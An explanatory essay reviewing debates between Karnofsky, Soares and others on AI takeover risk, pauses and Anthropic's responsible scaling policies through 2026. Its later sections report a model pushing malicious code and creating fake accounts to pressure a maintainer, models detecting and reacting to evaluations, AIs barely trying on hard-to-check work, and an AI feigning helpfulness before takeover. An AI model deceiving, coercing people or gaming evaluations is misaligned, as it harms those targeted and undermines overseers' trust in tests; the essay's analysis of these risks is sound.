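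Some LessWrong readers drew on their own research. One had spent weeks trying to show that a certain kind of probability distribution must take a specific form, and became convinced that it doesn't. The reader then asked what purpose the result was meant to serve and how else to achieve it. If developers ask an AI with this habit for something impossible, it will look for another way to get what it wants, and is especially likely to find one where its aims differ from theirs. But the reader gave this argument much less weight than Soares did, because they thought researchers spend most of their effort finding useful partial theories and can replace the wrong parts fairly quickly. Another reader suggested that AIs might apply existing methods on a huge scale while humans still did the really new work.

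A later reviewer agreed more with Soares than with Karnofsky. The reviewer's own alignment research had led them to reflect a lot on their values, and they pointed out that Karnofsky was counting on an AI that could imitate researchers well enough to do the research but not well enough to copy this reflection. It isn't clear that any AI would meet both conditions. Still, the reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case.

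Philosophers have also questioned the step from useful habits to dangerous aims. Thorstad (2026) argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defense of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. It is easy to accept that a good researcher gathers knowledge and removes obstacles, as Alice does every day, but much harder to show that this extends to removing people. Soares would say that Alice's values stop her from going further, so a lot depends on whether training would give an AI those values.

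Karnofsky suggested that Soares should reconsider if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributor to a fairly good alignment paper while still seeming silly in many ways, and everyone was still alive. Karnofsky said he would move toward Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he considered a lot of existing alignment work hopeless. Karnofsky accepted that they might disagree about how impressive a paper was, and that each would then think events supported his own view.

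### Doing badly and surviving anyway

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help humanity die with more dignity. He imagined a researcher at an AI company who finds signs that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they can do, learn that nobody knows, and continue the project because others are close behind.

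Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds adds one bit. One more bit raises a 0.1% chance of survival to about 0.2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%. He thought humanity's chances were so low that even excellent work would barely change them, and that people would stay motivated if they aimed for dignity instead of survival. He didn't want them to pretend the odds were better or to bet everything on a clever scheme. He thought those who stayed realistic would be best placed to use any unexpected luck.

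Karnofsky replied on 14 March 2023 with "Success without dignity." He thought humanity had a nontrivial chance (more than 10%, according to a footnote) of avoiding takeover even if the safety field hardly grew and made no very surprising discoveries. He put the burden of proof on people who considered takeover nearly certain, because he saw it as a fairly specific outcome. He still offered a story of how things could go well, but conceded that many readers would find it vague and wishful, and that they might be right.

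Karnofsky's story starts with AIs that are roughly as capable as people. To be safe, they need human feedback accurate enough that they seldom gain by deceiving anyone. They also have to learn something like "do what the supervisor is hoping for" rather than "do whatever gets rewarded." He found this plausible because AIs pick up human concepts from text. It would help if people approved individual steps instead of only the results of long tasks, and if capable AIs didn't naturally form ambitious goals. He thought the models of early 2023 were a fairly good start, because they learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning.

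Companies could also take some simple precautions. They could train AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check randomly chosen arguments in depth. They could try hard to provoke bad behavior. They could also train AIs on readings of their own internal states, though that might only teach the AIs to hide those states. Karnofsky thought companies might take many of these precautions for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits.

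Even if this works, somebody else could build a more advanced or more careless AI. By then the world would have an enormous supply of AI researchers, who could work on safety but could also make AI more capable. Karnofsky thought any of these developments might be enough:

- Researchers find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, and most developers adopt it.
- Someone demonstrates the danger so clearly that governments enforce strict standards and monitoring.
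- Something else changes the situation, for instance if AIs become so good at fixing security holes that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

Safe AIs would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could help to keep it that way.

Karnofsky listed the main objections himself. One is that AI could go from human level to far beyond it before anyone has time to use the human-level systems. Soares expects something similar, which he calls the sharp left turn. His *A central AI alignment problem* compares it to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented condoms once they could reason well. He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new domains, but not the good behavior it learned in training. The other objections Karnofsky listed were the argument from the Slack exchange and the possibility that attack is so much easier than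 defense that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe.

He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right, but together they could still make the risk high. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). This is consistent with his modest claim of more than 10%.

One LessWrong reader accepted, as a weak default assumption, that a good future would take unusual luck. This reader argued that people who introduce a powerful technology have rarely foreseen its long-term effects, as with social media, and that humanity has never really controlled technological progress. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had more hope that governments would intervene directly once the danger was obvious. Another LessWrong reader argued that AIs learn human values more easily than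 difficult skills, because people write about their values all the time. Someone else replied that knowing how to make people happy is different from caring about it, and pointed to how autocrats tend to use unchecked power.

Karnofsky wrote that his post was "not meant to make anyone relax!" If humanity is near the middle of Yudkowsky's curve, extra effort achieves the most. Being there also changes which efforts are worthwhile. Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will mostly try to buy time and support brilliant researchers, whereas Karnofsky thought good communication, better security and imperfect standards could help too. He suspected that the more pessimistic view appealed to some people partly because it excused them from public relations and politics.

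### Their odds since 2025

In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky still felt "pretty good" about the post. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10 but thought things would probably turn out well anyway, and the published summary gives his odds as roughly 50/50. Some months earlier, he had privately shared a document called "Less Dignity, More Hope." He saw less dignity because even moderate attempts at regulation had met with intense hostility, and more hope because, contrary to some people's predictions, AI hadn't gone straight past human ability. By his count, researchers had already had two and a half years with models smart enough to study but too weak to take over.

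He was also encouraged that companies mostly trained AIs on short, well-defined tasks such as coding, rather than on the more open-ended goals he had expected and used in his failure story. An AI that learns to fake passing a test hasn't necessarily learned that gathering power is useful. But he expected the tasks to get longer, and he didn't know how AIs would generalize from them. He also noted that an AI planning a takeover might do best to be helpful and harmless until people had put it in charge of everything. So a lack of visible power-seeking is only limited evidence that an AI is safe, though he thought the models of 2025 were too unreliable to be hiding power-seeking.

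*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares thought it more than 50% likely that humanity has less than ten years left. He compared this to predicting that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. He didn't consider the outcome inevitable, and the Hugging Face attack gave him some hope because it publicly illustrated parts of his argument without any known lasting harm. Taken literally, his number isn't far from Karnofsky's, but it covers only the next ten years. He and Yudkowsky argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

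Karnofsky's story drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarized Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and his hope that AIs will find the solution during a period of very rapid progress. Karnofsky's story relies on much the same hope. But Christiano also saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. If so, human-level AIs may have little time to do safety research, especially if a careful company's lead is as short as CA23 expects.

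### What the evidence of 2026 settles

AI can now do important original research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 480* that a startup called Physical Superintelligence had used AI to prove a conjecture in quantum computing. He thought it was quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge.

Such results show that AI trained by something like current methods can be useful for research. It is less clear whether the habits such research requires are dangerous. The conjecture was already well defined and a computer can check a proof, whereas Soares was thinking of research in which nobody has specified the next step. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, found that AIs seemed to barely try on conceptual work that is very hard to check. The same month, Anthropic published "Automated Alignment Researchers"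 (reprinted in the online magazine Fred Talks, 2026), so Karnofsky's proposed test for Soares is no longer hypothetical. But developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning than Karnofsky's imagined method did, so if their AIs turn out to have dangerous aims, he could reasonably blame that difference.

The evidence about obviously dangerous actions is clearer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though it caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also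 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

This counts against Karnofsky's hope that AIs would easily learn to avoid egregious acts. It is weaker evidence for Soares's whole argument, because the model was working on a test and wasn't obviously seeking power for later. A more hopeful assessment, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), found that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement wasn't keeping up with the rising stakes. Soares had said such improvements wouldn't reassure him, since he expected them before the sharp left turn. He admitted it was inconvenient that his theory predicted so little early evidence that could persuade skeptics.

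Models' suspicions also make good behavior in tests harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though this doesn't mean that it changed its behavior. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Discussing these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

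It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 attacked real people while often reasoning that they were part of a test, so suspicion can accompany worse behavior. People usually worry that a model will behave better, which would make the test results too reassuring.

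## Pausing AI development or adopting responsible scaling policies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. In September Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published statement of what protections a company would need before going further if its AI had certain abilities. Karnofsky had helped METR develop and promote the idea of RSPs, and people kept telling him to say publicly whether he wanted a pause. He did so in *We're Not Ready* on 27 October, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit in early November.

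### The pause he wanted and the ones he expected

Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon on something like the current path. He also thought there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years. In that case, he thought nobody could have adequate protections ready, because good security takes years to build and alignment needs breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. He thought even decades might not be enough time to prepare.

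If everyone shared his views, he would want a global pause, backed by regulation, on three kinds of work:

- improving the general abilities of AI beyond the current state of the art, including by training larger language models
- building more of the hardware that is most useful for large training runs
- finding new algorithms that could contribute significantly to the first

During the pause, people could still improve narrow applications or make models harder to misuse. The pause would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before anyone went beyond that point. Karnofsky thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades.

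He hadn't held this view a few years earlier. By 2023 he thought researchers could learn a huge amount from the models they already had, and he couldn't rule out that a modestly larger one would be catastrophically dangerous. He also worried that a model that seemed safe might not stay safe if someone stole its weights, because the thief could later make it more capable without an expensive new training run, for instance by giving it better tools.

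But he thought campaigning for this pause might produce only a partial one, covering some countries, activities or companies. If only some countries paused, researchers could move to the others. If a ban covered large training runs but not work on algorithms or chips, these would keep improving, and progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended or developers found a way around it. A badly written law might work as an honor system, in which cautious people drop out and careless people race ahead. Rules against releasing models but not against training them could have the same effect.

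Karnofsky would probably welcome a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best current models, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly bound the risks. He thought such a law would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He would consider it bad if a president imposed a pause through patchily enforced executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn. He had little confidence in either judgment. Neither pause restricts chips or algorithms, and he was willing to accept weak enforcement of the law at first, so he was mostly relying on public support to make the pause last and improve.

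### A compromise with people who worry less

Karnofsky didn't think he could build a big coalition for the pause he wanted. Some people found the risks far-fetched. Others expected safety research to keep up, partly because more advanced models would help with it. Others thought the risks were small enough that staying ahead of rival countries mattered more. He thought all of them could support a conditional pause, one that starts only if stated conditions are met. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help build a bioweapon, for example, loses little by agreeing to stop if it does. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that people should prepare for a pause, since they could tighten the conditions later.

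He also thought that good regulation would be very hard to design, and that companies could learn from a first attempt. He said that RSPs weren't enough and that regulation "should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves." He expected governments to treat company policies as a minimum if there was political support for strict rules, and thought voluntary conditions would be better than none if there wasn't.

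Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also expected RSPs to make regulation easier. He thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring protections that would often cause temporary pauses. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, was more critical of the pause campaign. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, was glad that campaigners were building public support but thought they had no coherent policy to offer, whereas an RSP ties each increase in scale to test results.

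A defender of the open letter replied that the letter also would end the pause only once someone showed that the risk was under control. This commenter wanted an outside body to decide when a pause should end, because a company that decides for itself is under the same competitive pressure that drives the race. Karnofsky agreed that regulation was necessary, so the two disagreed mostly about whether voluntary policies would lead to it.

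### What the critics objected to

In Karnofsky's failure story, A and B argue about who has to prove what, and his readers had the same argument about RSPs. Akash Wasil, one of the most persistent critics, believed that companies had refused to take on the burden of showing that it was safe to build bigger models, and that RSP supporters had therefore settled for asking them to check for obvious danger and then consider stopping. Another commenter replied that a good RSP would require a strong safety argument before each risky step, and that Anthropic already had such an argument: its models had failed tests of dangerous abilities, so they were probably safe. The commenter put the overall risk below 1% for as long as a company could use this argument, but expected the argument to fail eventually. It failed for biological weapons in May 2025, when Anthropic decided it could no longer make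 a good enough case that the risk was low.

Critics also objected to the name. One said that "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate, given that some experts put the risk of catastrophe from the next level of systems at 1%. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* expected anything called a responsible policy to offer near certainty that it wouldn't kill everyone. Karnofsky pointed out that METR had edited its description of RSPs to make their limits clearer. But critics wanted such warnings in the companies' policies, which policymakers are more likely to read than a forum post.

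Another reader questioned whether compromise was appropriate, arguing that nobody negotiates with a would-be killer over how many limbs to give up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%. Karnofsky replied that being a compromise counted in a policy's favor but wasn't decisive. He was trying to win over people who wanted less caution because he thought that would achieve the most.

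The same reader raised a more difficult objection to Karnofsky's remark that it felt "icky" to fight an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution. The reader argued that an RSP isn't an improvement if people do mistake it for a solution, because companies have more reason to pass tests than to be safe. Whether the reader is right depends on how governments react. Anthropic later blamed governments' slowness on a shift toward competitiveness and economic growth, which is different from the false reassurance this reader feared, but Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of the cause.

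On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader cited surveys in which the public seemed to support a strictly enforced global pause, and argued that moral stigma could shut the industry down even without laws. Another doubted that this support would extend to chips, since a hardware pause of more than ten years might effectively dismantle Nvidia and cost many people their jobs. A third thought the damage would depend on the details, since chipmakers might find new business in hardware that monitors how people use it.

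Another forum reader agreed with the first half of the post and asked how much Karnofsky's financial interests explained the second half, where he supported RSPs. He had disclosed those interests in the post's opening lines, but disclosing them doesn't show how much they influenced him. The policy he promoted would cost Anthropic much less than the pause he said he would prefer. But he also publicly endorsed a pause in principle, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to protect the company.

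Some people also accused safety advocates of hiding what they thought. One reader was surprised at how quiet Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy had been since GPT-4's release in March. Wasil reported that others saw RSPs as a deliberate attempt to weaken the policy debate. Wasil wasn't convinced, but said he would have been less critical if METR and Anthropic had said as plainly as Karnofsky now did that regulation was needed. Karnofsky worried that people might mistake his silence for opposition to a pause. His post cleared this up, but it came seven months after the open letter and only days before the summit.

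### Whether the 2023 policy could force a halt

Wasil also complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it continue. A defender, whom another commenter took to be an AI company employee, called the complaint lazy and quoted the policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build bigger models outstripped its ability to comply with the required safety procedures.

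The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before release, experts would also have to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

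Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Wasil. He said the release conditions didn't limit training, and the security conditions were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted. He couldn't see how Anthropic would ever be unable to continue if it wanted to. The defender replied that Anthropic would still have to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready, but conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause and that a lot depended on the ASL-4 requirements, which Anthropic hadn't written yet. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic could have let an outside board decide whether it could proceed.

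Habryka was right about ASL-3. Anthropic introduced those protections in May 2025 and kept developing new models. The requirements for the later levels, however, were so difficult that meeting them might have meant stopping development for years.

### How Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic said in a 2024 revision that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). It dropped the commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that outside experts must review in some circumstances.

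Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy. Karnofsky (2026) explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the higher levels were generally understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause. He thought that if Anthropic stopped alone, some competitors would see an opportunity.

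He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment.

The evidence was also much less clear than he had expected. Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, but more than nine months of work, including a randomized trial, hadn't shown that the risk was high. This is a serious problem for conditional pauses. A pause that requires proof of danger may come too late, but a company that must pause whenever it can't prove safety may have to stop long before anyone else sees a reason to.

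Karnofsky credited Anthropic's RSP with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California, New York and the EU began requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But Karnofsky didn't think governments had come close to requiring pauses or particular ambitious protections, so the policies hadn't produced the agreement on conditional pauses that he had hoped for in 2023.

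His position had changed less than it might seem. He had already preferred non-binding commitments in February 2023, and METR's first description of RSPs included an escape clause that let a company continue development if its rivals' work was too dangerous and it had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In 2026 he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and that he would now tone down the alarm in that clause.

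Other people had understood the policy as a promise, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that it was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many promises, including the one not to proceed when that would be dangerous (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. Under a copy of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

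Anthropic has met at least one of the new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters. This supports Karnofsky's claim that companies do more when a goal is ambitious but achievable. It doesn't show whether companies would do something that seriously hurt their business.

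### A delay without a binding promise

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic justified the new policy mainly as a response to a coordination problem among developers. But Karnofsky doesn't see the race that way and didn't consider better coordination a key aim of RSPs. By June, Anthropic was openly interested in coordination and wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, whereas OpenAI said that democratic governments should make the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic argued that a pause would need several leading labs to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

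On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its new safety policy concerning AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that the company based this on models it expected to build and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. Under the old policy, a similar finding might have required a halt.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage saying the company had decided that its alignment and security weren't good enough for the next generation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security,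 on top of the dozens it had already moved, and that it might extend the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors didn't react badly to the delay, at least that day.

This looks much like a conditional pause, because Anthropic set a standard, found that it was falling short of it and waited. But Amodei presented the pause as voluntary and didn't attribute it to the RSP. There is still no well-known case of a company halting development because such a policy forced it to. One commenter on the February changes had argued that a company would only ever pause if its leaders already wanted to, whatever they had promised, and the delay fits that view. The delay is also far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old requirements might take. One LessWrong reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have had a gap anyway.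 Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were fake.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted laws to slow AI development but still called stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of what Amodei proposed but considered even the best safety practices at Anthropic woefully inadequate.

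### When governments step in

The US government has already made a developer withdraw models against its will, which no RSP has done. In early June 2026, an executive order directed agencies to define which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) reported that supporters of a market-led approach were happy that the program was voluntary.

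On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that a licensing system now existed in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

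In 2023, a reader of "We're Not Ready" guessed that a president couldn't legally stop companies from building bigger models. The withdrawal shows that officials can at least take finished models off the market with powers they already have. But it applied only to the use of one company's models for 19 days, not to training, so it resembles the partial measures Karnofsky doubted. It also depended on executive power, which a later administration can use differently.

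The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closer to the law he thought he would welcome. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it hasn't passed. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argued that it would make existing systems illegal. If so, the bill is much stricter than Karnofsky's example, which would have let companies keep training models up to the size of the best current ones.

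Companies' and legislators' positions overlap more on AI that builds better AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban covering such AI a priority for the next Congress. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period on itself.
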